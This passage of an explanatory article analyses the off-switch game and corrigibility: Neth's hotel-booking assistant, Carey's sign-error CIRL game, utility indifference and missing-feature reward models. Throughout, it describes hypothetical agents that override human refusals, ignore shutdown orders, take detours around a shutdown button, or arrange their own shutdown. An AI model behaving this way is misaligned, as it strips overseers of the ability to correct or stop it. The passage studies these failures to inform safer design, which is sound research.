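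That conclusion is fragile when the robot assigns zero probability to U being negative. It then expects a rational human to approve every time, so waiting and acting are worth the same and Δ is zero. If asking reduces utility even slightly, acting becomes the better choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that when communication reduces utility, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. The original theorem also assumes that the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) studies what happens when the human and the robot have different information.

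The robot waits because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, and the action went ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p·E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would have no reason to wait.

### When the human may err

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the correct objective, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

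Corollary 1 treats the extreme case, a robot that is certain the action is worth u. If u is positive, a robot that waits loses u whenever the human wrongly stops it, so Δ = −u·(1 − π(u)). If u is negative, the robot could switch itself off and get 0, but if it waits, the human might wrongly approve the action, so Δ = u·π(u). (The published paper swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. A robot that is certain of u therefore has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake, however rarely.

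The robot's certainty has this effect whether or not it is right about u. That certainty can also come from how the robot computes its belief. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom made 30 noisy comparisons between options. Robots that reduced this evidence to a single best estimate of the human's utility function discarded the remaining uncertainty and never deferred. Given the same evidence, robots that kept an approximate probability distribution deferred in some cases. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an ordinary neural network trained to predict preferences also discards this uncertainty.

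Theorem 2 covers the cases in between. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and it gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ²·E[π̇] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π̇ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human's probability of approving an action rises with the action's value. Its average, E[π̇], measures how closely the human's choices follow that value. C is the event that the human corrects the robot by stopping an action it would have taken or allowing one it would have dropped.

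The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[π(U)·U] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves −μ times the probability of a veto, plus the σ² term. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the result is μ times the probability of approval, plus the same σ² term. In both cases, the first term is −|μ|·Pr(C).

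The term |μ|·Pr(C) is the average loss that corrections would cause if they were independent of the action's value. The term σ²·E[π̇] is what the robot gains because corrections do depend on that value. This gain is large when the robot has much to learn and the human's choices are informative. If approval does not become more likely, on average, as the value rises, the robot never gains by waiting. For a noisily rational human with noise β, the slope π̇ is π(1 − π)/β, so a very noisy human gives the robot little reason to wait.

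Suppose the human judges an action's value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 10, and approves the action if the judged value is positive. The robot estimates the action's average value μ to be 10. If the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 20, the two terms are about 6.5 and 3.3, so Δ is 3.2 and the robot waits. If the standard deviation is 5, the terms are about 0.6 and 1.9, so Δ is −1.3 and the robot acts at once. Now suppose the correct standard deviation is 20 but the robot believes it is 5. It bypasses the human, expecting to gain 1.3, but on average does 3.2 worse than if it had waited. Its estimate of the average value is correct, so the loss comes entirely from overconfidence.

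Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same lesson for designers, warning that "an agent that is overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct". They also warn against too much uncertainty. In a version of the game where the robot serves an unknown customer and receives a noisy observation of what the customer wants, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. More uncertainty than that makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work. They also acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might take the option Arbital describes and disable its switch while it learns.

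### Alice and the hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that slight doubt about the human can be enough to end an AI's deference. He adapts Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, the assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice approves 60% of the time and the hotel is then worth 30 on average.

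Neth makes the assistant more confident. Its belief about the hotel's value is now uniform from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still asks, as Theorem 1 requires.

Now let each answer have a probability ε of being misleading, so that Alice sometimes rejects a hotel she would like or approves one she would dislike. The value of asking and complying becomes

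0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. An assistant that expects more misleading answers than that books without asking.

The threshold is low because asking could only ever save 0.5, the 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel times an average loss of 5. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief and any pattern of human error, without assuming a normal distribution. It follows from their result that waiting beats acting at once when

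P(bad) · P(veto | bad) · average harm > P(good) · P(veto | good) · average benefit.

For the hotel with ε at 2%, the left side is 0.1 × 0.98 × 5 = 0.49 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.02 × 45 = 0.81, so the assistant expects false "no"s to do more harm than true ones prevent.

Greater confidence lowers the threshold further. If the assistant's belief ran from −1 to 99, a rate of one misleading answer in ten thousand would be enough to stop it from asking. Neth points out that such a case exists for any error rate above zero.

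The exact threshold depends on how Alice errs. In Neth's example, she is as likely to reject a hotel worth 90 as one worth 1. Under the softmax rule, most of her errors would concern hotels she hardly cared about either way. The assistant with the belief from −10 to 90 would then keep asking until about 8% of her answers were misleading. This threshold is much higher, but an ordinary human could still exceed it.

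An assistant may get misleading answers because it mishears Alice, or because she lies, deceives herself or answers strategically. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a case in which the human has made no mistake. People sometimes cannot rank two options because each is better in a different way. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes they have a complete ranking will treat the difference as an error.

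A designer could try to restore Theorem 1 by programming the assistant to treat every answer as correct. Neth doubts that this would work, because an agent that cannot model people as sending misleading signals would do badly at many practical tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. The change would also replace one error in the human model with another, because the assistant would become certain that Alice disliked the hotel after a single misheard "no".

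### Hearing an answer and complying with it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that an agent which maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' theorem never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it decides. The agent can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have anyway.

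Deferring removes that freedom, because the assistant cannot then book after Alice says "no". Neth therefore distinguishes asking and complying from asking and then choosing freely. The table uses the assistant's own estimates to compare both options with booking at once, which is always worth 40.

| Chance of a misleading answer | Ask and comply | Ask, then choose freely | Booking after a "no" |
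|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | −5 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | −0.83 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 | 2.76 |
| 5% | 38.45 | 40 | 11.07 |

At a 2% error rate, the probability that Alice would like the hotel even though she said "no" is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 15.5%. The assistant therefore judges her refusal to be probably sincere, unlike the ice-cream assistant, which ignored requests because it judged them to be probable slips. The hotel assistant still books, because it would gain 45 on average if she would like the hotel and lose only 5 if she wouldn't, which gives an expected value of 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.76.

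The assistant would book after either answer, so it loses nothing by asking Alice, but complying with her answer would lower its expected reward by 0.32. If it asks and then books regardless, she can still use the off switch, but doing so has no effect. The assistant becomes unwilling to comply at the same point at which it would start to override a "no", because complying and booking at once differ only when she refuses.

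*Deference done better*, a paper on when to trust experts, defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. The assistant values Alice's answer as evidence, or at least does not mind having it, but it does not defer to her in this sense, because it would rather decide about the hotel using its own opinion.

Neth also describes agents that would not want to hear the answer. Good's theorem does not hold for some agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, since new evidence might mislead them. Bradley and Steele (2016) showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it also fails for some agents with imprecise probabilities. An agent that is not certain it will update correctly can sometimes do better by avoiding information. A realistic agent would have reason to doubt this, since exact updating, like exact planning, is computationally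 intractable in general. A designer might avoid the first two problems by choosing a standard expected-utility maximiser, though Neth replies that risk-averse people may want risk-averse assistants. Misleading answers are harder to design around, because they stop even an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions from deferring.

### When the prior is wrong

Now suppose the assistant has this prior because of poor market research or a sign error in the code, and the hotel is actually worth −5 to Alice and every other customer.

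In that case, booking at once loses 5 every time. If the assistant asks and complies, Alice says "no" 98% of the time and loses nothing, but she mistakenly approves the booking the other 2% of the time, so the average loss is 0.1. The assistant expected to gain 0.32 per customer by booking without asking, but it loses 4.9 more than if it had asked. If it had assumed Alice was perfectly reliable, it would have asked, and the average loss would have been only 0.1 even with the same wrong prior.

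A much smaller error in the prior can also reverse the decision. If the average benefit stays at 45 and the average harm at 5, and 2% of answers are misleading, asking is better whenever more than about 16% of customers would dislike the hotel. The assistant believes the share is 10%, so an error of about six percentage points is enough to make it override people when it should comply.

Neth concludes that the off-switch game does not solve its intended problem. Its appeal was that designers would not have to write down a correct reward function, because the robot would defer. But once the robot accounts for the possibility that answers are misleading, whether it defers depends on its prior over people's preferences. Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

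That comparison may be too pessimistic. A designer who is unsure of the prior can deliberately make the assistant more doubtful, and in this example the extra caution loses little. If only 10% of customers would dislike the hotel but the assistant believes that 20% would, it asks unnecessarily and loses 0.32 per customer out of a possible 40. The opposite error can lose 4.9. But the designer still has to know which way to shift the prior, and the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the loss from caution grows with the number of actions available.

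An anonymous referee objected to Neth that a robot should not always defer if it has good reason to doubt that an answer reflects what a person wants. Milli and colleagues had made a similar case for disobedience. The hotel example supports them when the prior is correct. Of 10,000 customers, 9,000 would like the hotel and 1,000 would not. With 2% misleading answers, 180 of the first group and 980 of the second say "no". Overriding every refusal gains 180 × 45 = 8,100 and loses 980 × 5 = 4,900, for a net gain of 3,200.

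Neth agrees that this reasoning looks acceptable from outside if the prior is reasonable. He objects that the robot would reason exactly the same way from a strange prior. The referee is right about what a well-calibrated assistant should do, but Theorem 1 had seemed to make calibration unnecessary.

The net gain also counts only the value of the hotel. The assistant overrules 980 people who meant what they said in order to help 180 who did not, and many people would mind that even if the hotel turned out to be tolerable. If being overruled reduced a customer's reward by more than about 2.8, the assistant should comply with a "no". The assistant could avoid a penalty for ignoring answers by not asking, though, so the designer would also have to penalize booking without permission, and a penalty above 0.32 for that would be enough here. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown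 problem* that an agent which cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it. But that concern has to be part of the reward the agent pursues, so the designer still has to get the reward right.

Neth also argues that we shouldn't tolerate a robot's failures to defer on the assumption that they would be rare. He says that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to justify that assumption. He borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident people would accept the orange sky, and slightly doubts that their answers are reliable, might carry out the plan without asking.

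Thorstad is more hopeful about high-stakes cases. He treats a shutdown request as a credible signal that continuing might be catastrophic, particularly if people can express how worried they are. The request should make the robot take rare disasters more seriously, and because disasters are so bad, many robots would then prefer to stop. He cites Neth as a critic of this approach. Thorstad holds that anyone who expects a robot to resist even after such a request must defend the assumption that it will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

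To represent his argument in the hotel example, suppose the assistant moves one percentage point of its belief from the ordinary bad outcomes to a disaster worth −1,000. Asking could now prevent an average loss of 10.45 instead of 0.5, and the assistant would keep asking until more than 20% of answers were misleading. A small probability of disaster therefore makes it far more willing to defer. But in Neth's original example, the assistant believes nothing worse than −10 can happen. If it is wrong about that, an urgent "no" can persuade it that Alice would dislike the hotel, but not that the booking would be a disaster.

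## A sign error in the reward function

The ice-cream and hotel assistants went wrong because of their probabilities, but an agent can also go wrong because of the formula that turns θ into a reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a small game in which the programmers may have typed a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents the paper as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*.

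The game is a version of the supervision POMDP, so a human operator gives orders and only the agent acts. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the operator knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

There is a 90% chance that the agent has the correct formula and a 10% chance that it has 2 + 52θ instead. The agent knows the true odds on θ but never considers that its formula might be wrong. It assumes that the operator picks an order at random with probability ε, which is below 1%, and otherwise gives the best order.

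Let b be the agent's probability that θ is 1. A sound agent values the risky action at 2 − 52b, so it prefers that action only if b is below 1/52, or about 1.9%. At the initial 50%, it would take the safe action. If the operator orders the risky action, b falls below 0.5% and the agent obeys. So the operator can get a sound agent to take the better action whatever θ is.

A faulty agent values the risky action at 2 + 52b, which is at least 2 for every possible b. The safe action is worth 1, so the agent takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, and no order can change its choice.

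The agent is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of games. If the operator always orders the better action, her expected reward is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

She can't improve on this, because the sound agent already earns the most reward it can in each case and the faulty one ignores her. But she would do better to leave the agent switched off.

### In what sense the posterior is wrong

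Milli and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires a correct posterior over θ, and Carey says that the faulty agent's posterior is incorrect and won't converge to the truth. The agent starts with the right prior and updates by Bayes' theorem, but it uses its faulty formula both to value actions and to predict what the operator will say.

Under the faulty formula, the risky action is best whether θ is 0 or 1. The agent therefore expects the operator to order the risky action in both cases, and it treats an order to play safe as a random slip. Because it considers that slip equally likely for either value of θ, the order gives it no information and b stays at 50%. If the operator asks for the safe action only when θ is 1, b should be close to 100%. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the agent expects slips equally often under either value.

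Correcting b wouldn't help either, because the harm comes from how the agent interprets θ. An agent that knew θ was 1 but used the faulty formula would value the risky action at 54 instead of 28, and so would prefer it even more strongly.

The faulty agent thinks the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 54, and assigns no probability to −50. When θ is 1, the true reward is outside the family of rewards the agent can consider, so the guarantee's most basic condition is not met. When θ is 0, both formulas give 2, so the error does no harm.

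The faulty agent can learn nothing that would correct its real mistake, like the system that could learn only humanity's favourite colour of paperclip. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave a similar example before CIRL existed. In it, an agent must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain how. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

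### A shutdown instruction

Carey next asks whether an off switch can rescue the game. Soares and colleagues had set out five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
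4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal.

They knew of no utility function that met all five. Carey tests his agents against the first four.

In the new version of the game, the risky action takes two steps. After the first step, the agent reaches a state where the operator can order it to shut down, for a reward of 0. The faulty agent expects a reward of 28 from continuing. It believes the operator would want it to continue under either value of θ, so it treats the shutdown order as another mistake and ignores it. The best expected reward is still −1.05, and the agent fails the requirement to shut down when told.

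Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when ordered to. The agent knows this and makes all its other choices as before. In Carey's simple policy for the operator, she always orders the safe action, then orders shutdown if the agent starts the risky one anyway. The sound agent earns 1 and the faulty agent earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

She can do better if her orders depend on θ. When θ is 0, she orders the risky action and lets the agent finish it. When θ is 1, she orders the safe action, and orders shutdown if the agent disobeys. Her expected reward is then

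0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45.

This policy doesn't require her to know whether the agent is faulty. An agent that was never faulty would earn 1.5, so the override recovers almost all the reward lost to the bug. Carey's 0.9 is enough to show that a positive reward is possible, as he intended, but it understates how much the override helps.

### A way around the button

The hard-coded response changes what the agent does when it receives the order, but not its objective. The faulty agent enters the button state only because it expects the operator to let it proceed. Carey therefore adds a route to the risky action that bypasses that state.

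An operator who picks at random among four orders will choose shutdown a quarter of the time, so the faulty agent puts the chance of an accidental shutdown at ε/4, or less than 0.25%. Since the agent stands to lose 28, this risk lowers its expected reward by less than 0.07. But the detour doesn't lower its reward, so the agent takes it, and the best expected reward falls back to −1.05. If the agent assumed that the operator never slipped, it would be indifferent between the two routes.

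A sound agent that has been told to go ahead has the opposite incentive. The operator's order may have been a slip, and passing the button gives her another chance to prevent a loss of 50, while an accidental shutdown would lose only 2.

The faulty agent now violates the requirement not to prevent shutdown. Carey considers the requirement about building other agents violated too, since an agent that can avoid its shutdown button might also build a successor without one.

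### A large reward for shutting down

Rewarding the agent for shutting down stops the faulty agent from avoiding the button, but it makes the sound agent shut down too. In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) sets the agent's reward for shutting down at 100, while the operator still gets nothing from it. The sound agent prefers 100 to the 1 or 2 it could earn by working, so it also heads for the button. Every game ends in shutdown, and the operator's expected reward is 0.

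No other fixed reward for shutdown would do better. To keep the faulty agent from taking the detour, the reward must be at least 28. The sound agent never expects more than 2 from its work, so a reward that large will make it quit. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this dilemma. If the reward for shutdown is too low, an agent will give up some reward to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to get them to press it. An agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people shut it down.

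Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends agents that want to be shut down and considers the danger of manipulation less serious than it looks. On this view, the desire acts as a tripwire, because an agent that works out how to escape human control will use its freedom to switch itself off. Carey's faulty agent fits this description fairly well. But the sound agent can reach shutdown in two moves, so it never does any work. A practical version would have to make shutdown hard to reach except by doing the job.

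Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. By that standard, the faulty agent behaves well when θ is 1. The sound agent's shutdown is still a failure, because it leaves the normal task undone.

### Making the agent indifferent

A subtler remedy is to give the agent exactly as much reward as it loses by shutting down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person who is ready to detonate explosives at the first sign that an AI has turned on humanity. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator first, unless it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding.

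To arrange this, Armstrong picks a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that will trigger the explosives if it comes out as 1. Let U₁ and U₀ be the AI's expected utilities, given the history so far, if X comes out as 1 or as 0. In worlds where X is 1, its utility u becomes

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The two outcomes now have the same expected utility, and Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X don't depend on the probability of either one. The designers need access to u but don't have to understand it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, likewise present such methods as a form of control that works even when nobody fully understands what the agent's reward implies. This is useful when the reward may contain a sign error.

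In Carey's simple version, an agent that reaches the button state receives as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on, which is 28 on average for the faulty agent. He then gives the detour a small reward. If that reward is −0.01, the faulty agent goes through the button state, where the operator can stop it. His original policy again earns 0.9. A sound agent at the button now values shutting down and carrying on equally, and the better policy earns 1.45 only if that agent follows the operator's order to carry on.

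If the detour gains 0.01, the faulty agent takes it, and the best expected reward is −1.05. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small cost, because an agent might find another use for the hardware or computing power that runs its shutdown mechanism.

Armstrong defines the correction so that it equalises the two outcomes of X in worlds where X happens and leaves utility unchanged in worlds where it doesn't. This is a weakness because the detour leads to a world without the button, where the correction has no effect. Armstrong had warned that an AI able to improve itself might undermine the method by raising the value of defection in such worlds.

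Soares and colleagues calculate the compensation separately for each action a₁ that the agent might take before anyone decides whether to press the button. If U_N is the utility of normal operation and U_S the utility of shutdown, the agent receives U_S plus the correction

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

when someone presses the button. Its expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not anyone presses it. The agent won't pay even a tiny cost to change the chance of being shut down. But it won't pay a tiny cost to remain able to shut down, either. In their example, an agent is writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. Carey's gain of 0.01 has the same effect.

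This version has another flaw. The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, which leads it to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10 and the agent builds the arm.

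Carey also considers compensating the agent for everything it could have earned by avoiding the button. The agent would then be indifferent between the two routes, and its choice would be undefined. If the designers broke such ties by having the agent obey the operator, it would defer to her in every button state, because a perfectly compensated agent is always indifferent when it can shut down. This would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

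Later work has fixed some of these faults. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a variant called causal indifference. The agent prepares both for receiving a shutdown order and for not receiving one, and ignores its own influence on which happens. In Carey's game, an agent on the detour would be unable to obey the order, and a large enough penalty for that would outweigh a gain of 0.01. Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep the operator properly informed, so she might not know when to stop it.

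*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from a similar sequence of failures in a grid world. An agent crossing the grid ignores shutdown requests. If the designer forbids that, the agent makes a detour to disable them, and if the designer rewards shutdown, it doubles back to trigger them. Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent them. The solution then scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent now goes straight to its target and accepts any request on the way.

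Hudson notes that this doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking requests when blocking doesn't reduce its reward, so the designers must ensure that interference always loses the agent at least a little reward. In Carey's game, the method would work when the detour lowers the reward by 0.01 and fail when it raises the reward by 0.01, because the bonus is the same on both routes.

The table gives the operator's best expected reward in each version of the game.

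| Version | What the faulty agent does | Best expected reward | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | −1.05 | (no button to test) |
| Agent may ignore a shutdown order | Ignores it | −1.05 | Shut down when told |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 1.45 | None in this game |
| Hard-coded shutdown, free detour | Avoids the button | −1.05 | Don't prevent shutdown; build only agents that obey it |
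| Reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts down, as does the sound agent | 0 | Don't cause shutdown; otherwise pursue the normal goal |
| Compensation, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 1.45, if ties go to the operator | None in this game |
| Compensation, detour gains 0.01 | Avoids the button | −1.05 | Don't prevent shutdown; build only agents that obey it |

### How much depends on the numbers

Carey judges each version by whether any human policy earns a positive reward, and the answer depends on his choice of payoffs and probabilities. If q is the probability that the agent is faulty, the best expected reward without a working override is

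1.5 × (1 − q) − 24 × q = 1.5 − 25.5q,

where −24 is the average of 2 and −50. This is negative only if q is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. With a 5% chance of a fault, the operator would gain 0.225 by using the agent, button or no button. If q stays at 10% but the harm is less than 29, the game is also worth playing.

The value of a working override is 25q, which is 2.5 with Carey's numbers. If only one agent in a thousand had the bug, the value would be 0.025, which is small compared with a normal reward of about 1.5. But the value grows in proportion to the harm, so the override would still matter a great deal if the risky action could be catastrophic.

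The faulty agent's disobedience doesn't depend on any of these choices. It would ignore the operator even if bugs were one in a million. It would also ignore her if the coefficient were 1 instead of 52, because 2 + θ is also never below 2.

Whether the agent ignores a correct order depends on the kind of error. Suppose the programmers get the sign right but underestimate the harm, giving the agent the reward 2 − 3θ. When θ is 1, the agent assigns the risky action a reward of −1, although the operator's true reward is −50. Some values of θ still explain why she might order the safe action or a shutdown, and the agent obeys both orders. This fiftyfold error does no damage in this game, whereas the sign error leaves no value of θ under which her order makes sense.

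Carey says that an erroneous prior would produce the same problems with only a trivial change to the game. This is true of a prior that excludes θ = 1, but a few repeated orders would overcome one that is merely lopsided, as in the ice-cream example. Carey doesn't estimate how often programmers make the damaging kind of error, so his 10% is an illustration.

Sign errors happen in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the reward in a project to train a language model with human feedback. A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that affected how far the model strayed from natural language. Together, the two reversals trained the model to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible. The researchers called the result "maximally bad output". The incident doesn't show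 how a CIRL agent would respond to such a bug, because the model was not a CIRL agent and had no shutdown order to follow or ignore.

### Is an implementation error a fair test?

A commenter who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the assumptions behind the off-switch result, calls misspecification a real problem but notes that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. As far as the commenter knows, the researchers who proposed CIRL never believed that it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* supports this reading, since it left misspecified models to future work. Failures caused by an incorrect posterior also don't refute a theorem that assumes a correct one.

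Carey argues that people need a shutdown button precisely when everything else has failed, including the code that was supposed to make the agent listen. A guarantee that holds only if the prior and the reward function are free of errors wouldn't protect them then. He doesn't claim that this refutes the theorem. But to rely on it, designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter and implement the necessary approximations without serious bugs. Carey adds that a wrong discount rate or a robot that confuses two different actions could cause related problems.

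The same commenter allows that some methods are more fragile than others. A shutdown mechanism can have bugs too, but it doesn't have to be perfect if its failures are independent of the agent's other faults. Suppose the hard-coded response fails 10% of the time, as often as the reward formula does. The agent then causes the loss of 50 only when both fail and θ is 1, which happens in 0.5% of games. The operator's best expected reward is 1.2. It is −1.05 when the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because a single bug then causes both the harmful action and the refusal to stop.

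The detour removes that independence, because a faulty agent that avoids the button makes the mechanism fail when the operator needs it. Carey's proposal for a small, verified shutdown module therefore also requires an agent with no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but his paper doesn't construct one, and a payoff of 0.01 is enough to make his own attempts at the right incentives fail.

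## A robot whose reward model lacks something the human cares about

Carey's faulty agent considered the right quantity but gave it the wrong sign. A reward model can also leave out something the human cares about, such as whether a cup stays upright. In that case, no set of weights on the robot's features can express what she wants. The robot still tries to explain her orders with the features it has, so it may misread a sensible order or dismiss it as a mistake.

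### Too few features or too many

Milli and colleagues simulated this problem in their repeated game. At the start of each episode, the computer draws the human's ten weights from a standard normal distribution. In each round, it offers ten actions and draws their features from the same distribution. The simulated human orders one of the actions under the softmax rule, with β = 2, and the robot takes the action it rates highest.

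This robot acts on the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, rather than on the posterior mean. This estimate ignores the prior and is easier to compute. A wrong β doesn't affect the robot's choices, because it only scales all the weights by the same factor.

Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they would have with the correct model, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often. The robots with missing features could earn less than a robot that always followed orders. The robots with extra features earned more than the obedient robot, and in the long run their advantage over it reached the maximum possible, because they could learn to give the extra features no weight.

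The setup determines the size of the long-run effect. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, and the one the human orders is worth about 3.3. Because the missing features vary independently of the known ones, the robot eventually learns the right relative weights for the known features and chooses as if the missing ones didn't exist.

| Relevant features the robot knows | Long-run reward per round | Compared with obeying |
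|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | about 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.1 |

This robot can lack nearly half of the relevant features and still do better than obedience, but only because the human makes so many mistakes. If she always ordered the best action, obeying would earn 4.7, and a robot missing even one feature would earn less by disobeying. The features in this simulation are also equally important on average. Missing one feature that mattered as much as the other nine combined would reduce the robot's reward about as much as missing five ordinary ones.

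### Orders that no weights can explain

In Milli and colleagues' example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The robot always overrides an order to take the middle action, because no θ in its hypothesis space makes that action optimal. Suppose the human ordered it because the other two have a side effect. If the designers add a third feature that is 1 for the outer actions and 0 for the middle one, the weights (1, 1, −3) give the three actions scores of −5, 0 and −1. These weights make the middle action optimal, so the robot can obey the order.

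The same thing happens with more actions. Each action is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and a set of weights defines a direction in it. The best action is the point farthest in that direction, so only the outermost points can be best. With one feature, the ten actions lie along a line, and only the two at the ends can be best. In the simulation, a robot that knows two features can explain an order for about 5.5 of the ten actions on average, and one that knows three can explain an order for about 8.2. A robot that knows nine or more can explain an order for any of the ten actions.

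Removing a feature removes a dimension from the space in which the robot compares actions. This can leave a good action surrounded by others, so that no reward weights make it optimal. Adding features spreads the actions out, which helps explain why irrelevant features make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

### Ten rounds of obedience

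Orders that no θ can explain also give the robot a way to check its own model. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood robot obeys the human's first order whenever some θ makes that order optimal, so if it refuses, no θ can explain the order. They have to cap the size of the weights, since otherwise the robot could always make the order slightly more probable by scaling them up. A robot that uses the posterior mean may refuse an order because of its prior even when some θ explains it, like the assistant that was 99% sure its user loved vanilla. They therefore see no equally simple test for that robot, even though it is optimal when the model is correct.

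To test whether it lacks features, the robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each of the ten orders, it then estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action. If the human rarely gives orders that no θ can explain, the robot's choices should match nearly all ten orders. If too few match, the robot infers that it lacks features and obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

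The test would also catch Carey's sign error if the same agent played his game repeatedly. If θ is 1, the operator would keep ordering the safe action, and the agent couldn't explain those orders. It would therefore fail the test and remain obedient, so the loss of 50 would never occur. If θ is 0, the agent would pass, but its error would be harmless.

But the test can miss a badly incomplete model. A robot that knows only three of the ten features loses about 0.9 per round by acting on its own estimate. It can still explain at least 82% of the orders on average, so it will explain all ten orders in more than one episode in eight.

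A robot can pass the test even if the human cares about none of the features in its model. With ten features, it can explain any single order, so it matches all ten orders and passes every time. It then chooses actions unrelated to her wishes and earns an average of 0, compared with 3.3 for obedience. The test fails here because it lets the robot use a different θ to explain each order. If the robot had to predict the tenth order from the other nine, it would succeed only about one time in ten. This stricter test would have to allow for human error, because even a correct model can't predict every order from a noisy human.

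### When the robot confuses two actions

Carey describes a fault that even the stricter test would miss. In each round of a repeated game, the human chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. The robot's model treats them as a single action, a, and whenever the robot decides to take a, it performs a⁻.

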